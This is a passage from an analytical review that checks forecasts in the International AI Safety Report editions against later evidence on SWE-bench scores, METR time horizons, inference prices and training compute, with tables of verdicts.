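By the January 2025 edition, the top score had risen from 26% in the interim report to 42%, and all 19 leading entries were newer than the interim report. The edition also mentions a rise from 22% to 45% between April and August 2024, but on a smaller, higher-quality selection of problems. OpenAI had released such a selection, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024, with 500 problems that professional programmers had screened for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. OpenAI reported 71.7% on it for o3 in December 2024, just too late for the edition's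 main text. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

OpenAI gave up on the benchmark on 23 February 2026. It had audited 138 problems, 27.6% of the Verified set, that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. For example, a test can require a function name that is not in the issue. The audit also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data, which is hard to avoid when the projects and their fixes are public. Epoch AI's page on *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) has rated the benchmark "Flawed" since September.

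These two faults push scores in opposite directions. The audit's percentages imply that about 82 problems, or 16% of the set, are faulty, and a capable model could lose points on them unfairly. But a model that had memorized the published fix could pass even a test that nobody could have anticipated from reading the issue. Scores above 80% may therefore be partly due to memorization, and a difference of a few points between two recent models means very little. Leaked answers are unlikely to be the main reason for the earlier climb from 2% to more than 40%, however, since models made similar progress over the same period on a separate set of tasks.

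### How METR estimates a time horizon

That separate evidence comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI. A SWE-bench score gives the share of problems a model solves, but not how large a job it can take on. METR therefore measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page it updates with new results, gives horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%.

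The estimate takes several steps, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes:

1. METR collects software and research tasks of very different lengths. The original ones ran from one second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).
2. People with the relevant expertise do the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
3. Each model attempts each task about eight times, with scaffolding that lets it run code and use tools.
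4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve in the fourth step is a logistic one. It can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half. To find the 80% horizon, set p to 0.8 and solve for t, which gives t = h / 4^(1/b).

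In the 2026 edition, the best systems had a 50% horizon of just over two hours and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, about a fifth as long. People who want a system to succeed four times in five, rather than one in two, therefore have to give it much shorter tasks. If the same curve held at the extremes, a 99% success rate would require tasks about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or well under a minute. That last figure is unreliable because a few faulty tasks are enough to distort the curve near 100%, but it does show why a system with an impressive 50% horizon can still need constant checking.

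A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. The model itself may finish such a task in minutes, or fail after running all night.

### From minutes to days

*Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR (2026) published on 29 January, introduced a revised set of tasks and new estimates for 14 models. It is the source of the table's estimates for GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 appears in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), and METR added the estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its web page on 8 May 2026.

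| Model | Released or tested | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The horizon's estimated growth rate depends on the starting year. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up since 2024. The January 2026 estimates give a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Later estimates are around four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months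 for METR's 80% horizon. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gives four to four and a half months, and Anthropic says roughly four.

The choice of doubling time greatly affects any extrapolation. Tenfold growth takes about 3.3 doublings, which is nearly two years at seven months each, 13 months at four months each and less than ten months at 89 days each. The long series averages over years in which developers built models quite differently, while the short one depends on so few models that a single one can easily change the result. Four months is probably the best single figure for 2024 to early 2026, but it is a poor basis for predicting much about 2030.

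METR also corrected its own numbers in March 2026, lowering the values for recent models by up to 20%, as reported in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The January figures in the table predate this correction. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so with a four-month doubling time it moves a model back by little more than a month. But because the cut fell mainly on recent models, the 89-day figure now looks somewhat too fast.

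A more serious difficulty is that METR has few tasks hard enough to test the most capable models. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs easier tasks that the model usually completes and harder ones that it usually fails. Few of its tasks take people longer than 16 hours. Once a model passes about half of the longest tasks, estimating its success rate on even longer ones is guesswork, and a different result on two or three tasks can change the horizon by many hours. METR therefore calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, and gave Mythos Preview only a lower bound. In June, it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and described the resulting figures as not robust.

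The curve assumes, perhaps wrongly, that each doubling in human time is an equal step in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. He let the slope of the relation between human time and AI difficulty vary to fit the data, and used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

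Much of the table's rise from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet crossed the flat stretch, where a small improvement in ability produces a large increase in minutes. Later models needed a larger improvement in ability for a comparable increase. If Fithian is right, ability accelerated even while the doubling time held steady, at least up to the length of METR's longest tasks.

### The half-hour figure

The 2026 edition used METR's work to state that AI agents could "reliably" complete some tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year before. By May 2026, METR was reporting an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That is about six times as long, but the comparison is fair only if both numbers measure the same thing.

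The half-hour figure and the May figure of three hours measure very nearly the same thing. The chapters behind the summary make clear that "reliably" means an 80% success rate on METR's software tasks, and they give the length as 25 minutes in one place and 30 in another. The May figure also comes from METR and uses the same success rate. METR had changed its set of tasks in between, but when it re-estimated 14 models with the new set, most results stayed within the earlier margins of error. The March correction lowered recent values, so it can't have produced the increase either. Three hours is also well within the range of the tasks, unlike the same model's 50% horizon. The half-hour figure was therefore out of date by 8 May 2026, three months after publication.

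Another of the edition's figures was out of date before publication. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the most capable systems reached 50% success only on tasks of just over two hours. Five days before the edition came out, METR published an estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is still more than four hours after subtracting the full 20% for the later correction. The writers had stopped taking in evidence by December, so the outdated figure was a result of the production schedule rather than a mistake.

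The edition's treatment of the trend is easier to fault, because it gave only the slower of METR's two published doubling times. It used seven months and inferred that, if the trend continued, AI could complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and of several days by 2030. At that pace, an 80% horizon of half an hour in November 2025 would have reached three hours around the middle of 2027, but it took about five months. METR's original paper, which the edition cites, had already mentioned a possible acceleration, and in July 2025 METR put the faster doubling time at four months. Even at that pace, the horizon would not have reached three hours until October 2026, so no published trend would have predicted the date correctly.

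The report's cautions have held up better. Bengio and colleagues pointed out that an 80% success rate would be too low for many professional settings, which is hard to reconcile with the word "reliably" in their own summary. They also noted that METR's tasks leave out much of what makes ordinary software work difficult, such as incomplete information, limited resources and coordination with others. In one study they cite, an agent wrote working code, but people still had to put considerable effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

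Fithian's result also casts doubt on the comparison with the previous year. Almost all of the rise from under 10 minutes to half an hour falls in the range where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI, so that tripling was probably a smaller improvement than it sounded, and the sixfold rise that followed was probably a much larger one.

### Test tasks and real projects

Both full editions include the judgement that AI can't carry out multi-day projects on its own. By the spring of 2026, the best models had an even chance of completing METR's sixteen-hour tasks, the equivalent of two working days. The main dispute about these numbers is whether the models can do the same with a real project.

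The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks leave out the messier parts of people's jobs because they need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. He compares METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google have released about how their own staff use AI. The length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extensions of METR's trend predict, and he finds that the gap is widening. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) supports him, reporting that people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

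Company data are harder to compare over time, however, because employees choose which tasks to give the AI, whereas METR gives every model the same tasks. Employees are likely to choose harder and vaguer tasks as they come to trust the tool, so the success rate can stay flat even as the model improves. Naam's claim that benchmark horizons overstate what AI can do unsupervised in an office is well supported. His claim about the rate of growth is weaker, since five months of data from one company can't show whether progress was slow or the tasks got harder.

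METR has tried to close the gap with new evaluations of public models, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. METR estimated how long people would need for the longest tasks, so these human times are less certain than those for the short tasks.

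Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI, its researchers found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who helped to write the reports, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised. The gap is probably due to how models are trained. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, works best when a computer can recognise a good result immediately. It helps much less when success is vague or takes months to show, as with the choice of a research direction.

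Evidence from Anthropic also suggests that AI had become important to projects that last for months. METR spent 11 weeks studying how the company uses AI in its own research and reported on 5 November that the scores of Anthropic's models on a broad index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Yet people remained in control of the research, and most of the benefit came from using models as assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR saw only "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

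The port of Bun is good evidence that AI agents can complete a very long task when the specification is precise, but weak evidence about projects without one. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. Its developers wrote it largely in a language called Zig and in 2026 used AI agents to port it to Rust, a language that rules out many common memory errors. Bun is a large piece of real software, but porting it is close to an ideal job for an agent, because the old program defines exactly what the new one must do and existing tests can show where the two differ. Passing those tests does not prove that the new code is secure or easy to maintain. Anthropic, which sells coding agents, has owned Bun since December 2025, so it had a strong reason to make the port succeed.

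OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is a similar case from research. People had chosen the problem and a computer could check the result, but an independent project lasting several days is still hard to dismiss.

### Verdicts on coding and agents

| Judgement | Made in | Verdict | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can assist programmers and write short programs | Interim report | Standing as a minimum, overtaken as a limit | December 2024 |
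| Agents are "particularly unreliable" at tasks with many steps | Interim report, January 2025 edition | Standing as a comparison with short tasks, overtaken for well-specified software tasks of up to about three hours | 8 May 2026 |
| Agents are improving rapidly (2.2-fold and 7.1-fold gains) | Interim report | Standing | December 2026 |
| AI can do small to medium-sized software tasks | January 2025 edition | Standing as a minimum | December 2026 |
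| AI cannot independently carry out multi-day programming or research projects | January 2025 and 2026 editions | Overtaken where the goal is precise and a computer can check the result, standing for open-ended projects | 8 May 2026 for programming, 8 September 2026 for research |
| AI reliably completes some software tasks of about half an hour | 2026 edition | Overtaken | 8 May 2026 |
| The best systems reach 50% success on tasks of just over two hours | 2026 edition | Overtaken | 29 January 2026 |
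| Task length doubles about every seven months | 2026 edition | Standing as an average since 2019, overtaken as a guide to the recent pace | 29 January 2026 |

The verdict on multi-day projects is the least secure. It counts a 50% success rate as enough to show that AI can do a task, because neither edition specifies how often an agent would have to succeed. If the required rate were 80%, the judgement would still stand for programming as well, since the 80% horizon in May was only about three hours.

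## The cost of running models

An agent that works for hours uses a great deal of computation, so it may be too expensive to use even for a job it can do. A judgement about capability is therefore incomplete without some idea of the price. The interim report and the January 2025 edition treated the cost of running models very differently.

### What the two reports said

The interim report discussed inference mainly as an expense for developers. Companies were expanding their data centres to serve rapidly growing numbers of users. OpenAI reportedly spent $700,000 a day on running its systems in April 2023, and some estimates suggested that inference already used more computation in total than training. The report estimated that computing power per dollar was improving by roughly 30% a year for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation. It attributed a further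 10- to 100-fold gain to specialised circuits and less precise arithmetic. It also noted that a leading model is very expensive to develop but fairly cheap to supply to one more user.

The report's executive summary and capabilities chapter do not mention that users were paying less and less for output of the same quality. The report did not forecast stable prices, so this was an omission rather than a wrong forecast, but it was a large one, and the evidence already existed. A reader who relied on the 30% figure alone would have expected costs to fall by about 40% in two years, when prices for a given level of performance were falling much faster.

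The January 2025 edition filled the gap. Bengio wrote in its executive summary that the market price of a given capability had "dropped sharply", and the capabilities chapter put the fall at "multiple orders of magnitude". Its main example dates from before the interim report. Generating a million words cost users about $25 with GPT-3 in 2022 and almost $1 in 2023 with Llama 2 7B, a Meta model that performed equally well. The edition warned that some of the fall might come from lower profit margins, and that the size of the fall depends on the benchmark and score chosen. It added that o1-mini, a small reasoning model, writes a long chain of thought that users pay for but cannot read.

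The same edition explained why costs might rise. Two studies had found that a model's performance improves roughly with the logarithm of the computation it uses on each problem, so each equal gain requires multiplying the computation by the same factor. If ten times as much computation adds five points to a score, adding another five takes a hundred times the original amount. The chair's note concluded that inference scaling makes models more expensive to use. It also cited R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as evidence that researchers were lowering these costs.

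The edition therefore said that AI was getting both cheaper and more expensive, but it was referring to different costs.

### Three costs that are easy to confuse

AI companies mostly charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. The *price per token* is usually quoted per million tokens, with a higher rate for output than for input. The *price of fixed performance* is the lowest available price for a result of a given standard, such as a score of 80% on a particular benchmark. The *cost of the best available result* is the cost of running the most capable system on a task, at the setting that gives the best answer.

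Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and writes 1,000 tokens to answer a question. The answer costs one cent. A year later, a reasoning model costs $1 per million tokens but writes 20,000 tokens, including its reasoning, to answer the same question. The answer now costs two cents, even though the price per token has fallen tenfold.

The new answer may well be better, in which case the cost of the best result has doubled. But if the new model can also match the old answer in 1,000 tokens, an answer of that quality now costs a tenth of a cent, and the price of the same performance has fallen tenfold. Someone who quotes only one of these figures can make it look as if prices only rose or only fell that year.

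Token prices are an even poorer guide to what agents cost. An agent rereads its instructions and earlier work at every step, so most of its tokens are cached input, which the provider has stored and charges for at a large discount. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the bill for a set of coding tasks at the list prices of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. At the highest thinking effort, cached input made up 94% of the tokens and 38% of the cost, while output made up 2.5% of the tokens and half the cost. An output token was about 50 times as expensive as a cached one.

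### List prices hardly moved

The most careful study of token prices, Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), covers January 2025 to July 2026. Zhu collected 21,024 prices for 3,208 models, recovering old price lists from archived web pages. When he tracked each model's own price from month to month, as statistical agencies do for many products, he found that prices fell by only about 7% a year. But the average price of available models with benchmark scores rose by about 7% a year.

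These figures miss most of the fall in the price of a given capability, because companies seldom cut the price of an old model and instead release a better one at a similar price. Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single capability scale and used regression to estimate how the price of a given capability changed over time. This method, called a hedonic index, is also common for computers, where a new machine often costs the same as the old one and does more. The price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%.

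Half of that fall came in February and September 2025, when strong, cheap new models arrived. The index showed no fall from January to July 2026, although the uncertainty is wide enough to allow a modest decline.

DeepSeek's R1 entered the index in February 2025. DeepSeek launched it at $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI was charging $60 for o1, about 27 times as much, and the two models scored similarly in mathematics. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, so other companies could run the model and compete on price. The drop was not all due to R1, because OpenAI's cheaper o3-mini entered the index in the same month. R1 also did not set off a general price war over existing models, whose prices barely moved that month. The chair's note was right that R1 made near-frontier reasoning available at a much lower price, which was its main effect on cost.

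### The price of fixed performance

Older studies found a far steeper fall. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects. The price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, a 286-fold drop in 23 months, or about 19-fold a year.

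Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI (2025) repeated this kind of calculation for several benchmarks and levels of performance. Prices fell by a median of 50-fold a year, but individual trends ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, so the median is a poor guide to any particular use of AI. These calculations use the price per token, so they overstate the saving when the cheaper model is a reasoning model that needs many more tokens to reach the same score.

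Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT FutureTech corrected for this in *The Price of Progress* (2025) by multiplying token prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, which gives the cost of the whole test. They did this for GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and mock versions of the AIME, an American mathematics contest. Then they removed every model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score, and estimated how the cost of a given score changed among the rest. That cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The result for SWE-bench Verified is much less certain than the others because it rests on only 19 models.

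They also give reasons for the gap between their estimate and Epoch AI's. One is counting tokens. Their data also start later, after what may have been an unusually fast early fall in costs, and cover nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

The table gives the estimates as annual factors, which are easier to compare. It adds two that Zhu cites, one from an OECD index that fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025 and one from a 2026 study by Emberson and Roodman of the cost of completing a task.

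| Source | What it measures | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Token price of the same model | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07-fold |
| Zhu | Token price at constant capability, all models | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |
| OECD | Quality-adjusted price, including image and audio models | March 2023 to January 2025 | 2.4-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run at a fixed score, best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
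| Emberson and Roodman | Cost of completing a task | Since 2023 | About 13-fold |
| Stanford AI Index | Token price at GPT-3.5's level, cheapest model | November 2022 to October 2024 | 19-fold |
| Cottier and colleagues | Token price at a fixed score, cheapest model | From 2023 | 50-fold (median) |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Studies that track the cheapest model at each level measure prices for a buyer who switches as soon as a better deal appears. Zhu's index covers the whole market, including expensive models that people may buy for their speed or out of habit. When Gundlach and colleagues included all the models in their data, their estimate of the price decline shrank by almost half. The period also matters. The studies that found the steepest falls start in 2022 or 2023, and even the cheapest models in Zhu's more recent data fell in price more slowly than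 earlier studies found.

The benchmarks used to measure quality can also distort estimates of how far prices have fallen. Six of the nine older benchmarks that Zhu was able to check showed signs that questions had leaked into training data. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models but greatly reduced the estimated fall in price under two of his three statistical methods. A price index depends on how much better one model is than another, and leaked questions can exaggerate that difference without changing the ranking.

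Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task by multiplying each model's token price by the number of output tokens it needed for a fixed set of tests. The token counts came from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which he had to apply to every earlier month. All twelve of his estimates are compatible with either a rise or a fall in price. His data include only 14 of the 87 models that determine the trend in Emberson and Roodman's data, so he does not claim to have refuted their 13-fold figure.

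An inconclusive result does not show that the cost of a task stayed the same. The MIT estimate is the best single guide to the price of fixed performance, because it counts the tokens and covers a fairly recent period. But it applies to a few benchmarks and to buyers who always choose the best value, so an office that keeps using the same model for the same work may have saved almost nothing.

### Why the same result got cheaper

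Smaller models were an important reason prices fell. The computation needed for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (weights) in the model. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and Llama 2 7B has 7 billion, a 25-fold difference, and the price in the January 2025 edition's example fell by about the same factor. Developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation, so that it keeps much of the larger model's ability. They can also build a "mixture of experts", a large model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. R1, for example, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

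Cheaper hardware contributed less to the fall in prices. To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues studied open-weight models. Any company with suitable chips can download such a model and sell access to it, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. After the researchers removed the effect of cheaper hardware from the price trend for these models, a fall of about 3-fold a year remained. They attribute it to better algorithms in a broad sense, which includes distillation, mixtures of experts and better training data.

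If hardware improves 1.3-fold a year, the interim report's figure, these two causes explain about a 4-fold fall. Competition could account for much of the rest, since prices fell somewhat faster for closed models, whose owners had larger profit margins to lose. In one middle band of GPQA Diamond scores, the price of closed models dropped suddenly while the price of open ones did not, which is hard to explain by technology alone. This split between technology and competition is approximate, because open and closed models may differ in more than their profit margins.

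Prices also fell at different rates for different levels of ability. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, but the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. New abilities therefore start out expensive and get cheaper quickly, while simple tasks were already cheap and had less room to get cheaper.

### The cost of the best result

The best results became more expensive to obtain, even as the cost of reaching any given result fell. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on their benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, as the models grew larger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, roughly half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending, so a buyer with a fixed budget would have seen scores improve about half as fast. Spending mattered much less for the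 mathematics contest and SWE-bench Verified.

The clearest example of the expense is o3's run on the first ARC-AGI benchmark in December 2024, which produced the result that surprised Bengio. The model was unreleased and had no price, so ARC Prize had to estimate one. It first estimated about $3,000 per puzzle for the high-computation setting, which scored 87.5%. In the spring of 2025 it raised this to around $30,000, assuming that o3 would cost as much as o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model (TechCrunch, *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*, 2025). By December 2025 it was using a figure of about $4,500, and GPT-5.2 Pro had just scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle.

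Gemini 3.1 Pro then reached 98% at $0.52 per puzzle, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. That is nearly 8,700 times cheaper than $4,500, with a better score, within about 15 months.

The 8,700-fold fall in cost is real, but it overstates the progress because it starts from o3's high setting. That setting used about 172 times as much computation as the standard one, so almost all of the money went on the last 12 points of o3's score. Dividing $4,500 by 172 gives about $26 per puzzle for the standard setting, and Gemini cost about one-fiftieth of that. The fall on a typical task may be less than 50-fold, because ARC-AGI had become famous and developers had good reason to train their models on similar puzzles.

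The ARC-AGI run also shows that the cost of the best result doesn't keep rising forever on the same test. Once a model gets nearly everything right, more computation can barely raise the score, and the top score becomes cheap to reach. The high costs are then on harder problems. OpenAI ran thousands of agents for its Navier–Stokes proof, which few universities could afford to repeat at commercial prices. It is unknown whether that kind of work will get cheaper as quickly as ARC-AGI did, because there is no second such result yet to compare it with.

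### Verdicts on running costs

| Cost | Judgement | Made in | Verdict | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | None on falling prices for users in the summary or capabilities chapter | Interim report | Omission, not scored | – |
| Price per token | AI has become "more affordable to use" | January 2025 edition | Undecidable | December 2026 |
| Price of fixed performance | The price of a given capability has "dropped sharply" | January 2025 edition | Standing | December 2026 |
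| Cost of the best result | Inference scaling generally makes models more expensive to use | January 2025 edition, chair's note | Standing for tasks at the limit of what AI can do | December 2026 |
| Cost of the best result | Researchers are succeeding in lowering the cost of inference scaling | January 2025 edition, chair's note | Standing | December 2026 |

The phrase "more affordable to use" can't be judged right or wrong for token prices overall, because the edition tracked them only at a fixed level of performance. The claim is correct by that measure. If it meant that companies would keep cutting their list prices, it was wrong about 2025 and the first half of 2026.

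## The forecast of training compute for the end of 2026

In the interim report's clearest numerical forecast, Bengio wrote that if recent trends continued, developers would by the end of 2026 train some models with 40 to 100 times as much compute as the most compute-intensive models of 2023, using methods 3 to 20 times as efficient. Although that date is near, the forecast is hard to check because companies rarely publish either of the numbers needed for the comparison.

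The forecast covers only the case in which the trends continue, so as worded it can hardly be wrong. It is more useful to check whether the trends did continue.

### Where the numbers come from

Training compute for leading models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Three years at that rate would multiply it by 64, close to the geometric mean of the forecast's range of 40 to 100. Growth of about 3.4-fold a year would give the lower end, and about 4.6-fold the upper.

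The efficiency range comes from gains of 1.5- to 3-fold a year. Over three years these compound to between 3.4- and 27-fold, so the upper end of 20 is lower than the stated rates imply. Threefold annual growth reaches 20 after about two years and nine months, so the starting point may have been the spring of 2024.

The January 2025 edition kept the fourfold annual growth rate but replaced the range with a single estimate of roughly 100 times more training compute by the end of 2026, rising to 10,000 times by 2030. The main text compared future models with GPT-4, released in March 2023. Fourfold annual growth from that date would give about 180 times more compute by the end of 2026, so 100 is conservative if the baseline is GPT-4, but high if it is a model from the end of 2023. The edition also settled on threefold efficiency gains a year, or about 27-fold by the end of 2026, and marked that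 rate as more uncertain than the others.

The 2026 edition gave a higher growth rate of fivefold a year. For 2030, it gave a 125-fold increase (5³) in the chapter's summary but a 3,000-fold increase (roughly 5⁵) in the main text. The larger number follows from the trend, since there are five years between the end of 2025 and the end of 2030, so the summary's figure is about 25 times too low.

### How outsiders estimate training compute

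Epoch AI's *models over 1e25 flop* lists 33 models that probably took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, which is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. The best estimates use the size of the model and of its training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵.

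If a company keeps those numbers secret, Epoch AI estimates the compute from how many chips the company used and for how long. If that is secret too, Epoch AI infers the compute from the model's benchmark scores. For models whose compute Epoch AI already knew, this last method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

### Three baselines and three answers

The largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. Whether that is close to the forecast depends on which 2023 model xAI's model is compared with. The table also includes a possible 2026 model at 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations.

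| 2023 model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Compute needed for 40x to 100x | Grok 4 | Possible 2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.4 to 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 50x | 130x |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.8 to 2.1 × 10²⁷ | 24x | 62x |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 to 5.0 × 10²⁷ | 10x | 26x |

The forecast looks most accurate with Inflection-2 as the baseline, but that choice is the hardest to defend. The interim report names Inflection-2 as the largest model with a *publicly reported* compute budget, whereas the forecast refers to the most compute-intensive models of 2023, reported or not. The report's chapter on the environment puts the largest training runs of that year at around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra. With that baseline, Grok 4 used only a quarter of the compute at the lower end of the forecast range.

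However, Grok 4 came out in July 2025, almost a year and a half before the forecast's date. If training compute had grown fourfold a year, it would have increased 25-fold between the releases of GPT-4 and Grok 4, and the estimated increase is 24-fold. Measured from Google's announcement of Gemini Ultra in December 2023, the same trend gives a 9-fold increase, and the estimated increase is 10-fold. Grok 4 was therefore on trend, and xAI had nearly matched its compute in February 2025 with Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok-3 was the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in the data behind Epoch AI's *model counts*, an extrapolation that implies around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

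The evidence on 2026 models is much weaker. The table's figure of 1.3 × 10²⁷ comes from *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*, a LessWrong forum post that attributes it to "probably Mythos 5, possibly GPT-5.5". Mythos 5 is an Anthropic model from June 2026. If the estimate is right, compute for the largest training runs grew about 3.6-fold a year from either GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra, slightly below the trend. The 2026 model would then be well inside the forecast range when measured against GPT-4, but well short of it when measured against Gemini Ultra.

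An informal estimate like this can't show whether the forecast is correct, and better information about 2026 would not be enough on its own. Bengio's interim report says that estimates for undisclosed models such as GPT-4 may be wrong by a factor of five. The top of the forecast range is only 2.5 times the bottom, so the uncertainty about a single 2023 model is enough to move the result from below the range to above it. Only a very large training run with disclosed compute would remove most of the doubt. At 2 × 10²⁷ operations, a model would reach 40 times the compute of Gemini Ultra and about 95 times that of GPT-4.

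### Why training compute became a weaker guide to capability

People forecast training compute because of *scaling laws*, patterns that researchers have found in how models improve. As developers increase a model's size and its training data together, its errors in predicting the next token fall along a smooth curve. Such curves have held across million-fold to billion-fold increases in compute. But they describe prediction errors rather than particular skills, and each curve assumes that the training method stays the same.

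Training compute became harder to estimate in 2024 for reasoning models, which were improving fastest. That year, developers began to use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning after pre-training. The formula above doesn't capture this part of training, because much of the compute goes into generating the model's attempts at each problem. Benchmark scores don't help with the estimate either, since a reasoning model can raise its score by thinking for longer. Epoch AI's list therefore gives no training compute figure for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and marks all three as speculative.

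GPT-5 shows that capability could improve greatly without a similar increase in training compute. OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Bengio and colleagues, yet it does better on a range of benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If both are correct, GPT-5 used at most about three times as much compute as GPT-4. Its time horizon on METR's tasks was about 60 times as long as GPT-4's.

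xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' improved methods. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, has said that a company needs to get its algorithms right in experiments before it commits to a long and expensive training run.

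Those experiments use a great deal of compute. Research and development accounts for most of the compute that AI companies use, according to Bengio and colleagues, and none of the failed or exploratory runs count towards the final model's total. In September 2026 Epoch AI began to publish estimates of how much computing capacity five leading developers devote to research, training and inference (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). A company's total across all three is probably now a better measure of its effort than the size of its largest training run.

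Larger runs may still have been useful. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, an informal forum comment, suggests that after GPT-4 the leading companies did not release much larger models that also used the latest methods until late 2025. It names Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as the likely first ones, with perhaps 10 to 25 times GPT-4's pre-training compute. If so, developers had put off improving their models through larger runs while they used a cheaper method.

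### How much more efficient training became

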